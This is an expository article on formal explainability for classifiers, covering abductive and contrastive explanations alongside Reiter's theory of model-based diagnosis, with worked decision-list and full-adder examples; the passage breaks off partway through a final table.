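# Model-based diagnosis as a way to explain a classifier's output: conflict sets, diagnoses and abductive explanations

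## A prediction and two questions about it: why this class, and what would change it

Model-based diagnosis is a method from artificial intelligence for finding the faulty parts of a device. It combines a logical description of how the device behaves when every part works with an observation of what the device did, and looks for the parts whose failure would reconcile the two. Raymond Reiter gave the method its standard theory in 1987. Formal explainability, which dates from 2018 and 2019, aims to explain a single output of a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "grant" and "refuse". The two fields share their central definitions. If each input feature counts as a component, the sets of features that explain an output are the same sets that a diagnostic program would compute if an observer reported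 a different output.

### Classifiers, consistency and entailment

A feature is one property of an input, and its domain is the set of values it can take. F = {1, …, m} is the set of features, numbered from 1 to m. The feature space 𝔽 is the set of all points x = (x₁, …, xₘ), where each xᵢ is a value from the domain of feature i. A classifier κ is a function that maps every point of 𝔽 to one class. The definitions below depend only on this function, whether the classifier is a neural network or a list of four rules. An instance (v, c), which is what we want to explain, is a point v together with its class c = κ(v).

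The running example comes from Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field. It is a decision list, which is a series of rules that a program tries in order until one applies:

- if x₁ = 1, predict 0;
- else if x₂ = 1, predict 1;
- else if x₄ = 1, predict 0;
- else predict 1.

In its original form, the list decides whether an animal is a dolphin. Features 1, 2 and 3 take the values 0 and 1. Feature 1 is gills (1 for yes), feature 2 is teeth (1 for many) and feature 3 is a beak. Feature 4 codes the lengths 3, 4 and 5 as 0, 1 and 2. The feature space has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 points, which the rules divide as follows.

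| Rule that applies | Condition on the point | Points | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | x₁ = 1 | 12 | 0 |
| second | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 6 | 1 |
| third | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₄ = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| default | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₄ = 0 or 2 | 4 | 1 |

The instance to explain is v = (0, 1, 1, 2), an animal without gills, with many teeth, a beak and the greatest length. The first rule does not apply, the second does, and the class is 1: a dolphin. (The survey itself explains the point (0, 0, 1, 2), the same animal with few teeth. The change of one value makes the example richer, as will appear.)

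A set of statements is consistent if some assignment of values makes all of them true, and inconsistent if none does. A set of statements T entails a statement φ, written T ⊨ φ, if φ is true under every assignment that makes all of T true. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so T ⊨ ⊥ means that T is inconsistent. T entails φ exactly when T together with the denial of φ is inconsistent. In the example, "x₁ = 0" and "x₂ = 1" entail "κ(x) = 1", so no point satisfies both and also "κ(x) ≠ 1". By contrast, "x₁ = 0" and "κ(x) ≠ 1" are consistent, since the point (0, 0, 1, 1) makes both true. Programs called solvers check consistency and entailment automatically. Marques-Silva reports that the best solvers for true-or-false variables routinely decide formulas with millions of variables.

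### Why this class: abductive explanations

Why did the list class the animal as a dolphin? One could answer by repeating the whole input, since all four values together certainly fix the class. A useful answer leaves out whatever made no difference. So let X be a set of features, X ⊆ F. It is a weak abductive explanation of (v, c) if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c.

A set of features X is a weak abductive explanation if fixing those features at their values in v guarantees that the classifier predicts class c, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a weak abductive explanation that is subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is also a weak abductive explanation.

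The AXps of the dolphin are easy to find by hand. Feature 1 belongs to every weak AXp, because the point (1, 1, 1, 2) agrees with v on every other feature and has class 0. The point (0, 0, 1, 1) also has class 0 and agrees with v on features 1 and 3, so neither {1} nor {1, 3} is a weak AXp.

Adding feature 2 gives {1, 2}, which is a weak abductive explanation, because holding x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 leaves six points and the second rule gives all six class 1. Adding feature 4 instead also works. Holding x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 2 leaves four points. The two with x₂ = 1 get class 1 from the second rule. The other two don't match the third rule, because x₄ is not 1, so they get the default, which is also class 1. Both pairs are minimal, since {1} fails and so does any set without feature 1. Any other weak abductive explanation must contain feature 1 and at least one of features 2 and 4, so it contains one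 of these pairs. The only AXps are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 4}. Having no gills and either many teeth or the greatest length is enough for class 1, whatever the values of the other features.

A reader of the decision list would probably have found the first of these and missed the second. The rule that applied tests gills and teeth, and nothing in it shows that a test on length could have replaced the one on teeth. Marques-Silva thinks rule lists and decision trees do not deserve their reputation for being self-explanatory. His evidence includes a small decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions, with five features. For one instance, the path through the tree tests all five, but the only AXp contains two of them. The number of unnecessary features on a path can grow without limit as the total number of features grows.

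Subset-minimal does not mean smallest. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, work through a university admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average. An applicant with all four gets in, and has three AXps:

- work experience and grades;
- work experience, first application and exam;
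- first application, exam and grades.

The last two are longer than the first, but they still count, because if any single feature is removed from either one, the guarantee no longer holds.

### What would change it: contrastive explanations

The applicant, or the dolphin, might care more about how the outcome could have been otherwise. Let Y be a set of features. It is a weak contrastive explanation of (v, c) if

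∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ F \ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.

Here the features outside Y keep their values in v, the features in Y can take any value, and at least one choice of values for Y gives a different class. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is again a subset-minimal set with this property.

For the dolphin, {1} is a CXp because giving the animal gills produces the point (1, 1, 1, 2), which has class 0. If feature 1 stays at 0, feature 2 has to change, or the second rule still predicts 1. Feature 4 has to change too, because an animal with few teeth and length code 2 reaches the default and is still classified as a dolphin. Changing both gives (0, 0, 1, 1), for which the third rule predicts class 0. Any weak contrastive explanation without feature 1 must therefore include {2, 4}, so the only CXps are {1} and {2, 4}.

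If X is not a weak abductive explanation, then some point agrees with v on X but has a different class, which is exactly the condition for the remaining features, F \ X, to be a weak contrastive explanation. Of the sixteen subsets of the four features, six are weak abductive explanations, and the complements of the other ten are the weak contrastive explanations.

Feature 3 appears in none of the four explanations because no rule tests for a beak. But a feature can be missing from every explanation of an instance even though the classifier uses it. In the survey's instance, (0, 0, 1, 2), the only AXp is {1, 4} and the CXps are {1} and {4}. Feature 2 is in none of these, although it has a rule to itself, because an animal of that length without gills is a dolphin whether it has few teeth or many. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva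 (2026) call a feature relevant to an instance if it occurs in some AXp, and note that the features that occur in some CXp are the same ones.

In the admissions example, changing any one feature of the applicant's record leaves the classifier's probability of admission above the 0.50 threshold. Losing the good grades lowers it the most, to 0.56. Every CXp for that applicant therefore has at least two features, so a rejection would have required at least two weaknesses.

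### A set of features is not a counterfactual input

A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a set of features, while a counterfactual input is a point in feature space, with the new values filled in. It is useful to keep the terms distinct, although writers often use "counterfactual" to mean "contrastive", as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) does in passing.

One CXp can correspond to many such points. For example, the animal (0, 0, 1, 1) has class 0, and its CXp {4} corresponds to two points, because setting x₄ to either 0 or 2 changes the prediction to dolphin. With a real-valued feature, there could be infinitely many. A CXp also doesn't guarantee that every change to its features will change the class. For the original instance, only one of the five ways to alter the values of features 2 and 4 gives class 0.

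Conversely, a counterfactual input may change more features than it needs to. The point (1, 0, 1, 1) has class 0 and differs from v on features 1, 2 and 4. These features form a weak contrastive explanation but not a CXp, since changing gills alone would have been enough. This happens in practice. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) ran an established search method for counterfactual inputs on tree-based classifiers for 21 datasets. Its points differed from the original in 20.6 features on average, against 2.0 for the CXps of the same predictions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, which minimises the total size of the changes rather than the number of features changed.

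Philosophers define counterfactuals differently. On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in all the closest situations where A holds. Ignatiev and colleagues apply this to classifiers by collecting every point of another class that differs from v in the fewest features. For the dolphin, the only such point is (1, 1, 1, 2). This leaves out the alternative of a shorter animal with few teeth, although {2, 4} is as good a CXp as {1}. The researchers could list all such points within five minutes for 3,327 predictions, but not for another 428. The completed lists had between 1 and 17,697 entries, with a median of 19.

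### Testing minimality one feature at a time

Ten checks are enough to test whether a weak AXp of ten features is minimal, although the definition of an AXp, read literally, requires checking all 1,023 proper subsets. Both weak notions are monotone, so every superset of a qualifying set also qualifies.

If X is a weak abductive explanation and X ⊆ X′, then any point that agrees with v on X′ also agrees with it on X, and so has class c. Hence X′ is also a weak abductive explanation. If Y is a weak contrastive explanation, then some point of another class agrees with v everywhere outside Y. When Y ⊆ Y′, that point also agrees with v everywhere outside Y′, so Y′ is also a weak contrastive explanation.

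Turned around, this means that every subset of a failing set fails. Each proper subset of X lies inside some X \ {t}, the set X with one feature t removed. If all of these fail, everything below them fails as well. So

X is an AXp if and only if X is a weak abductive explanation and, for every t ∈ X, X \ {t} is not,

and the same test works for a CXp with "contrastive" in place of "abductive". For {1, 4} it comes down to looking at {1} and {4}. The argument assumes nothing about κ. (Some authors speak of monotone classifiers, whose predicted class can only rise as feature values rise. That is a condition on κ, and a separate matter.)

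Subset-minimality became the usual standard mainly because a subset-minimal explanation takes less computation to find than one with the fewest possible features. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) find a subset-minimal explanation by trying to drop each feature once, with one solver call per feature. When they look for an explanation with the fewest possible features, the number of calls can grow exponentially.

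Monotonicity depends on requiring the class to hold at every remaining point. Suppose we instead accept any set of features that keeps the class at at least 80 per cent of the remaining points, counting all points equally. For the survey's instance (0, 0, 1, 2), holding feature 1 leaves twelve points, of which ten (83 per cent) have class 1. Holding features 1 and 2 leaves six points, of which four (67 per cent) have class 1. Adding feature 2 makes a passing set fail, so testing one feature at a time no longer proves that a set is minimal.

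### Where the definitions come from

Some explanations do allow a tolerance of this sort. Shih and colleagues compare theirs with "anchors", sets of feature values that make the same class highly likely under some distribution over the other features. For an AXp, that probability is 1 under any distribution. Feature scores are even less like AXps. SHAP, the best-known scoring tool, gives each feature a number that reflects how the classifier's expected output changes when that feature is added to others already fixed at their values in v. Fixing a high-scoring feature, alone or with other high scorers, is not guaranteed to keep the class the same. The drawback of the AXp's stronger guarantee is that it covers every point of the feature space, including combinations of values that may never occur.

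Two groups arrived at the abductive notion independently. In 2018 Shih and colleagues introduced it for Bayesian network classifiers, which predict from probabilities. They translated each classifier into a decision diagram and read the explanations from it. They called these PI-explanations, after the prime implicants of Boolean logic, which are minimal combinations of conditions that entail a given formula. A year later Ignatiev and colleagues reached the same notion from logical abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Their method needs no diagram and applies to any model that can be written as constraints for a solver. They tried it on neural networks. Other authors call an AXp a "sufficient reason" and a CXp a "necessary reason".

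The contrastive notion followed in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020). They based the definition above on Tim Miller's observation, from his survey of social science research on explanation, that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They also proved that the AXps of an instance determine its CXps and vice versa, citing two results from Reiter's 1987 paper on diagnosis for the decisive step.

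## Reiter's theory of diagnosis: system description, conflict sets and diagnoses

A technician can look for a fault by using rules of thumb learned from experience, which link symptoms to the part that has usually failed. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, used rules of this kind. Model-based diagnosis instead reasons from the design of the device, so it needs no record of past failures. Earlier programs that reasoned this way mostly dealt with electronic circuits and often assumed that only one part had failed. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) defines diagnoses for any number of simultaneous faults, in any system that can be described in logic.

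### Describing a system that may be faulty

A system is a pair (SD, Comps). Comps is a finite set of components, the parts that may be faulty. SD, the system description, is a set of logical statements about how the system behaves when its components work normally. An observation, Obs, is a finite set of logical statements about what the system did on some occasion. A diagnosis problem is the triple (SD, Comps, Obs).

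SD must describe each component's behaviour on the condition that the component is normal. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) shows why with a circuit of two gates, in which an or-gate outputs 0 although one of its inputs is 1. If SD stated without this condition that the gate computes "or", it would contradict the observation, and nothing useful follows from a contradiction. Reiter expressed the condition with the abnormality predicate Ab, which he took from John McCarthy's work on common-sense reasoning. Ab(c) means that component c is not behaving normally, and each statement about c's behaviour applies only if Ab(c) is false. SD and the observation are then consistent. The contradiction appears only when someone adds the assumptions that each component is normal, and the task is to decide which of these assumptions to give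 up.

Reiter's main example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits and outputs the result as two digits, the sum digit and the carry digit. It has five components: two and-gates A1 and A2, two exclusive-or gates X1 and X2, and an or-gate O1. (An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) Three statements describe the gates:

- AndGate(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → out(x) = and(in1(x), in2(x))
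- XorGate(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → out(x) = xor(in1(x), in2(x))
- OrGate(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → out(x) = or(in1(x), in2(x))

The first one means that if x is an and-gate and x is not abnormal, then the output of x is the "and" of its two inputs. None of the three specifies how an abnormal gate behaves, so this is a weak fault model.

The rest of SD gives each gate's type, restricts the circuit's inputs to 0 and 1, supplies the laws of Boolean algebra, and describes the wiring in seven equations such as out(X1) = in1(X2). The first two digits go to both X1 and A1. The output of X1 and the third digit go to both X2 and A2. The outputs of A1 and A2 go to O1. X2 outputs the sum digit, and O1 outputs the carry digit.

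The theory needs only a list of items, each with a default assumption that can be withdrawn, so a component need not be a piece of hardware. One of Reiter's sample statements is that an adult's heart, if not abnormal, beats between 70 and 90 times a minute. He also translates an existing model of medical diagnosis into his terms by treating every disease as a component. "Normal" then means that the patient does not have the disease, and each symptom implies that at least one of its possible causes is present.

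The theory also needs little from the logic. Reiter wrote SD in first-order logic, which allows statements about all or some objects of a kind, but his proofs assume only that every statement is true or false and that "and", "or" and "not" have their usual meanings. Wassermann notes in *Local Diagnosis* that most problems in the literature fit into propositional logic, which has only true-or-false variables. No program can decide the consistency of every set of first-order statements, so Reiter put the word "algorithm" in quotation marks. For a circuit like the adder, however, a consistency check only has to find out whether some Boolean equations have a solution.

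### Conflict sets: gates that cannot all be normal

Suppose that an adder receives the digits 1, 0 and 1, and outputs 1 as the sum digit and 0 as the carry digit. As statements, Obs is

in1(X1) = 1, in2(X1) = 0, in1(A2) = 1, out(X2) = 1, out(O1) = 0.

The right answer is two, or 10 in binary, so the sum digit should be 0 and the carry digit 1. Both outputs are wrong. In general, a system calls for a diagnosis when the observation contradicts the assumption that all components are normal:

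SD ∪ Obs ∪ {¬Ab(c) : c ∈ Comps} ⊨ ⊥.

Usually only some of these assumptions are needed to produce the contradiction. A set of components C ⊆ Comps is a conflict set if

SD ∪ Obs ∪ {¬Ab(c) : c ∈ C} ⊨ ⊥.

At least one member of a conflict set must therefore be abnormal. A conflict set is minimal if no proper subset of it is a conflict set.

The adder's wrong sum digit leads to the first conflict set. If X1 is normal, it outputs 1, the exclusive-or of 1 and 0. X2 then has 1 on both inputs, and if X2 is normal too, it outputs 0. The observed output is 1, so {X1, X2} is a conflict set.

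The wrong carry digit leads to another conflict set. If X1 is normal, A2 also has 1 on both inputs. If A2 is normal, it passes a 1 to O1, and a normal O1 then outputs 1. The observed output is 0, so {X1, A2, O1} is a conflict set. A1 is not in it because an "or" gate with 1 on one input outputs 1 regardless of the other.

These are the only two minimal conflict sets. To check this, let X1 misbehave and output 0. The other four gates can then all be normal: X2 outputs 1, A1 and A2 output 0, and so does O1, exactly as observed. Every conflict set must therefore contain X1. Now keep X1 normal and let X2 misbehave instead. The sum digit is no longer a problem, and the carry digit stops being one as soon as either A2 or O1 may output a wrong 0. A conflict set without X2 must therefore contain X1, A2 and O1. Both sets agree with those in Reiter's paper. Adding components to a conflict set gives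 another conflict set, so of the 32 subsets of the five gates, ten are conflict sets: eight contain X1 and X2, four contain X1, A2 and O1, and two contain all four of these gates. (The paper mentions twelve in passing, which does not fit its own two minimal sets.)

### Diagnoses: faults that would account for the observation

A conflict set says that something in it is wrong. A diagnosis commits itself on every component. It is a set Δ ⊆ Comps such that the observation is possible if exactly the components in Δ are abnormal:

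SD ∪ Obs ∪ {Ab(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬Ab(c) : c ∈ Comps \ Δ} ⊭ ⊥.

A diagnosis is minimal if no proper subset of it is a diagnosis. The adder has three minimal diagnoses, {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, the same ones that Reiter lists. The first row of the table gives the output of every gate in a working adder, and the other three rows give the outputs under each diagnosis. All three diagnoses lead to the observed outputs, 1 from X2 and 0 from O1.

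| Abnormal gates | X1 | X2 | A1 | A2 | O1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 | 0 (should be 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 and A2 | 1 | 1 (should be 0) | 0 | 0 (should be 1) | 0 |
| X2 and O1 | 1 | 1 (should be 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 (should be 1) |

In the first case, one wrong signal from X1 makes both outputs wrong. In the other two, X1 works and each wrong output has its own fault. Measuring the output of X1 would distinguish the first case from the others. A1 appears in no minimal diagnosis because it should output 0 here, and a wrong 1 would only make the observed 0 at O1 harder to explain.

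The set of all five gates is also a diagnosis, since a circuit in which every gate is faulty could output anything. Such a diagnosis is useless, and Reiter excluded it through his Principle of Parsimony, which led him to define a diagnosis as a minimal set of faulty components. Three years later, *Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) removed minimality from the definition, and recent work such as *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* (Hipler, Leucker and Rodler, 2026) also treats the two separately. Others, such as Wassermann, keep Reiter's usage, in which a diagnosis is minimal by definition but a conflict set need not be. The definitions above follow the 1990 usage, so a conflict set or a diagnosis is minimal only where it is called minimal. Under these definitions, the adder has 22 diagnoses, of which three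 are minimal.

Parsimony could also have meant accepting only the diagnoses with the fewest faults, but Reiter thought this unintuitive. It would discard {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, although either pair of faults would produce exactly what the observer saw. Components normally fail independently of one another, so one fault is usually more probable than two, and Reiter agrees that {X1} is the diagnosis to prefer. The medical model by Reggia, Nau and Wang, which Reiter translated, originally accepted only explanations with the smallest number of diseases, but he reports that Reggia's group had meanwhile accepted subset-minimality as well.

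### Dropping an assumption is enough

The definition of a diagnosis does two things to the components in Δ. It withdraws the assumption that they are normal, and it asserts that they are abnormal. Reiter's Proposition 3.4 says that for minimal diagnoses the assertion is unnecessary. Let us say that a set Δ restores consistency if

SD ∪ Obs ∪ {¬Ab(c) : c ∈ Comps \ Δ} ⊭ ⊥,

where the statements Ab(c) for the members of Δ have gone and nothing has replaced them. The proposition is then:

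Δ is a minimal diagnosis if and only if Δ is a subset-minimal set that restores consistency.

Every diagnosis restores consistency, because removing statements from a consistent set leaves it consistent. Conversely, every set Δ that restores consistency contains a diagnosis. Since Δ restores consistency, some assignment of values makes SD and Obs true and all components outside Δ normal. Let Δ′ be the set of components in Δ that are abnormal in this assignment. Then Δ′ is a diagnosis, because the assignment makes SD and Obs true with exactly the components in Δ′ abnormal.

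The minimal diagnoses are therefore the same as the minimal sets that restore consistency. If Δ is a minimal set that restores consistency, the diagnosis it contains also restores consistency and so must be Δ itself. No proper subset of Δ can be a diagnosis, since that subset would restore consistency too. Conversely, if Δ is a minimal diagnosis, it restores consistency, and no proper subset of it can, since that subset would contain a smaller diagnosis and Δ would not be minimal.

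We need not assert that the components in a minimal diagnosis Δ are abnormal, because this follows from the normality of the other components. In the adder, take {X2, A2} and assume only that X1, A1 and O1 are normal. X1 sends a 1 to X2, whose inputs are now both 1, so X2 should output 0. Its observed output is 1, so it is abnormal. O1 is normal and outputs 0, so A2 must be sending it a 0. Both of A2's inputs are 1, so A2 is also abnormal. Reiter proves the general result as Proposition 3.3.

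For a set that isn't minimal, dropping the assumption that its components are normal can give a different result from asserting that they are abnormal. The two conditions agree for every set under a weak fault model, but not always under a strong one, which also constrains what abnormal components do. De Kleer and colleagues introduced the kernel diagnosis for systems with strong fault models. For minimal diagnoses, the shorter condition, which only drops the assumption, is always sufficient. Some later writers start from that condition. For example, *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) bases its formal definition of a diagnosis on Proposition 3.4.

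### When there is no diagnosis

Reiter's Proposition 3.1 states that a diagnosis exists if and only if SD ∪ Obs is consistent. This follows from the shorter condition. Dropping every normality assumption leaves only SD ∪ Obs. If these statements are consistent, then Comps restores consistency, so some subset of Comps is a diagnosis. If they are inconsistent, adding statements about the components cannot make them consistent.

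The condition fails if, for example, a tester measures 1 at the first input of X1 and 0 at the first input of A1. SD contains the equation in1(X1) = in1(A1), because one wire leads to both inputs. The wire is the likely fault, but it is not one of the five components, and the equation carries no condition "if not abnormal". No set of faulty gates accounts for the measurements, so there is no diagnosis. To allow for broken wires, an engineer has to list the wires as components and make their equations conditional. Even this does not cover bridge faults, which are accidental connections between parts of a circuit that the design keeps separate. Randall Davis had analysed such faults, and Reiter concedes that they lie beyond his theory, because it requires a complete list, fixed in advance, of everything that might fail.

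The empty set is a diagnosis exactly when the observation is consistent with all components being normal. It is then the only minimal diagnosis, and no component needs repair.

### Minimal diagnoses are minimal hitting sets

Proposition 3.4 suggests finding the minimal diagnoses by testing each subset of Comps, smallest first, to see whether it restores consistency. This is practical for five gates, but 1,000 components have about 41 billion subsets of size four alone. Reiter therefore derived the diagnoses from the conflict sets instead.

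A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if no proper subset of it is a hitting set. Reiter's Theorem 4.4 states that the minimal diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. By Corollary 4.5, only the minimal conflict sets are needed. De Kleer and Williams (1987) independently published the same characterisation in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, in the same journal issue. Their treatment is less formal but includes a method for estimating the probability of each diagnosis.

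The proof rests on one fact. A set Δ restores consistency when SD and Obs are consistent with the normality of everything outside Δ. A conflict set is a set for which SD and Obs are inconsistent with the normality of everything inside it. Put side by side, the two definitions say that

Δ restores consistency if and only if Comps \ Δ is not a conflict set.

We also need the observation that every superset of a conflict set is a conflict set, because adding statements never removes a contradiction.

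Suppose first that Δ restores consistency, and let C be any conflict set. If Δ and C had no element in common, Comps \ Δ would be a superset of C and therefore a conflict set, which contradicts the fact above. So Δ shares an element with every conflict set, which makes it a hitting set for them.

Now suppose that Δ shares an element with every conflict set. It shares no element with Comps \ Δ, so Comps \ Δ is not a conflict set. By the same fact, Δ restores consistency.

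The sets that restore consistency are therefore the same as the hitting sets of the conflict sets, and the minimal ones among them are also the same. By Proposition 3.4, the minimal sets that restore consistency are the minimal diagnoses. This proves Theorem 4.4. For the corollary, note that every conflict set contains a minimal one, since Comps is finite. A set that hits all the minimal conflict sets therefore hits all the others as well. (Reiter's procedure for computing the hitting sets did contain a mistake, which Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson repaired in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, but the theorem does not depend on it.)

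For the adder, one can carry out the calculation by multiplying out brackets. Each minimal conflict set says that at least one of its members is abnormal, so the two together say

(X1 or X2) and (X1 or A2 or O1).

Choosing X1 satisfies both brackets. Without X1, the first bracket requires X2 and the second requires A2 or O1. This gives {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, the three minimal diagnoses found before. The theorem also implies that a single faulty component can account for the observation exactly when it belongs to every minimal conflict set, which in the adder is true only of X1.

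### From diagnoses back to conflict sets

Conversely, the minimal conflict sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal diagnoses, as Stern, Kalech and colleagues pointed out in 2012 in *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis*. The fact used above also proves this, with the roles of conflict sets and diagnoses exchanged.

The conflict sets are exactly the hitting sets of the sets that restore consistency. We have just seen that every conflict set shares an element with each set that restores consistency. Conversely, suppose a set of components C is not a conflict set. Then its complement, Comps \ C, restores consistency, and C does not hit it because the two sets are disjoint. Every set that restores consistency contains a minimal one, which is a minimal diagnosis, so C only has to hit every minimal diagnosis to be a conflict set.

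In the adder, a set that hits {X1} must contain X1. To hit {X2, A2} and {X2, O1} as well, it must contain either X2 or both A2 and O1. This gives back {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}. The two theorems together are the hitting-set duality: either collection, the minimal conflict sets or the minimal diagnoses, determines the other completely. (Stern and colleagues define a conflict as a verdict of healthy or faulty on every component, which matches Reiter's conflict sets under a weak fault model. The proof just given uses Reiter's definition and needs no such restriction.)

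Little of this argument is specific to faults, and Slaney, in *Set-theoretic duality*, states it for finite sets in general. If a family of subsets remains closed when one adds elements, as the conflict sets do, then the complements of the subsets outside the family form a second family of the same kind. Each family consists of exactly the hitting sets of the other. Slaney calls Reiter's theorem a trivial corollary, and complains that researchers in planning, constraint solving and other fields keep reproving the same result. The sizes of the two families add up to the total number of subsets, as the adder's ten conflict sets and 22 diagnoses add up to 32. If one family is small, the other is large, and with more than about fifty elements nobody can list both in full.

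### Why a correct output matters

The duality requires all the minimal conflict sets. Stern and colleagues warn that a set that hits only some of them may not be a diagnosis. A conflict set is easy to overlook when it involves a correct output. A second example in Reiter's paper, a device that Davis introduced, shows how this happens.

The device has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives 3 and 2 and should output 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3. Both adders should output 12, but the observer sees 10 from A1 and 12 from A2.

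Given the inputs, M1, M2 and A1 would produce 12 if all three were normal, but the observed output is 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict set. If it were the only minimal conflict set, each of the three, including M2, would be a possible single fault. But {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a minimal conflict set. If M1 and A1 are normal, M1 contributes 6 to the total of 10, so M2 must be outputting 4. If M3 and A2 are normal as well, A2 should add 4 and 6 and output 10, but its observed output is 12. M2 is not in this second set because the argument derives its output from the total instead of assuming that M2 is normal.

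The minimal hitting sets of the two conflict sets are {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. M2 can be at fault only together with M3 or A2. In the case of {M2, M3}, M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8, and their errors cancel when A2 adds the two outputs to get the correct 12.

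## Turning the search for an explanation into a diagnosis problem

A technician diagnosing the full adder takes the three input digits as given and asks which gates are faulty. To explain a prediction by the same method, we swap these roles, taking the classifier as given and treating its input features as the components that may be faulty. As the observation, we use the false statement that the classifier did not predict c. This statement contradicts the assumption that every feature has its value in v, and Reiter's theory requires only such a contradiction.

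Marques-Silva described the construction in a short note in his 2022 survey. It is a reduction, meaning that it rewrites any explanation problem as a diagnosis problem whose answers also answer the original problem. Anyone who has a program for diagnosing devices can therefore use it to explain predictions. The reduction does not provide a way to diagnose devices with a program for explaining predictions.

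### Features as components

Given a classifier κ and an instance (v, c), the diagnosis problem consists of the following parts:

- Comps is F, the set of features.
- SD is the conjunction, over every i ∈ F, of the statements (xᵢ = vᵢ ∨ Ab(i)).
- Obs is the statement κ(x) ≠ c.

The unknowns are the point x = (x₁, …, xₘ), which may lie anywhere in 𝔽, and the truth values of Ab(1), …, Ab(m). The statement xᵢ = vᵢ ∨ Ab(i) is equivalent to ¬Ab(i) → xᵢ = vᵢ, which has the same form as the statements about the adder's gates. If feature i is normal, it has the value vᵢ. SD is a weak fault model because an abnormal feature may have any value in its domain, including vᵢ, just as a faulty gate may happen to output the right digit.

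If every feature is normal, then x = v, but κ(v) = c, which contradicts Obs. So the construction always produces a system that needs a diagnosis, and the full set F is always a conflict set.

For the dolphin v = (0, 1, 1, 2), whose class is 1, SD consists of four statements:

- x₁ = 0 ∨ Ab(1)
- x₂ = 1 ∨ Ab(2)
- x₃ = 1 ∨ Ab(3)
- x₄ = 2 ∨ Ab(4)

Obs is κ(x) ≠ 1. Under the rules of the decision list, this is equivalent to x₁ = 1 ∨ (x₂ = 0 ∧ x₄ = 1).

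### Why the two kinds of sets coincide

Marques-Silva calls the result easy to see and gives no proof, but a proof takes only a few lines. For a set of features C, let a witness be a point x ∈ 𝔽 such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ C and κ(x) ≠ c. A witness agrees with v on C and still belongs to another class. We first show that

SD ∪ Obs ∪ {¬Ab(i) : i ∈ C} is consistent if and only if C has a witness.

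Suppose the statements are consistent, so that some choice of x and of the abnormality values makes them all true. For each i ∈ C, Ab(i) is false and (xᵢ = vᵢ) ∨ Ab(i) is true, so xᵢ = vᵢ. Since Obs is true, κ(x) ≠ c. Therefore x is a witness.

Now suppose that x is a witness for C. Let Ab(i) be false for the features in C and true for all others. The statements in SD about features in C are true because xᵢ = vᵢ, and the rest of SD is true because Ab(i) is true for the other features. Obs is true because κ(x) ≠ c, so the statements are consistent.

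With this equivalence we can pass from conflict sets to weak AXps. Each line below is equivalent to the one before it.

1. C is a conflict set.
2. SD ∪ Obs ∪ {¬Ab(i) : i ∈ C} ⊨ ⊥.
3. C has no witness.
4. ∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ C) → κ(x) = c.
5. C is a weak AXp.

The argument for diagnoses runs in parallel, with F \ Δ in the place of C.

1. Δ restores consistency.
2. SD ∪ Obs ∪ {¬Ab(i) : i ∈ F \ Δ} ⊭ ⊥.
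3. F \ Δ has a witness.
4. ∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ F \ Δ) ∧ κ(x) ≠ c.
5. Δ is a weak CXp.

A diagnosis must also be consistent with the assertion that everything in Δ is abnormal. This changes nothing here, because every feature outside C was already abnormal in the second half of the first argument. The diagnoses are therefore exactly the weak CXps, whether or not they are minimal.

Identical collections of sets have the same minimal members, so the minimal conflict sets are the AXps and the minimal diagnoses are the CXps. (Marques-Silva includes minimality in his definitions of conflict set and diagnosis, so he states the result for AXps and CXps directly.) Reiter's theorem holds for every diagnosis problem with finitely many components, so here the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps, and vice versa. The proof requires finitely many features, but it doesn't depend on how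 κ works or how many values a feature can take.

### The dolphin as a faulty device

Each row of the table is one consistency check on the dolphin. We assume certain features are normal and ask whether any point with class 0 remains.

| Features assumed normal | Values that follow | A point with class 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | x = (0, 1, 1, 2) | none | {1, 2, 3, 4} is a conflict set |
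| 1, 2 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | none | {1, 2} is a conflict set |
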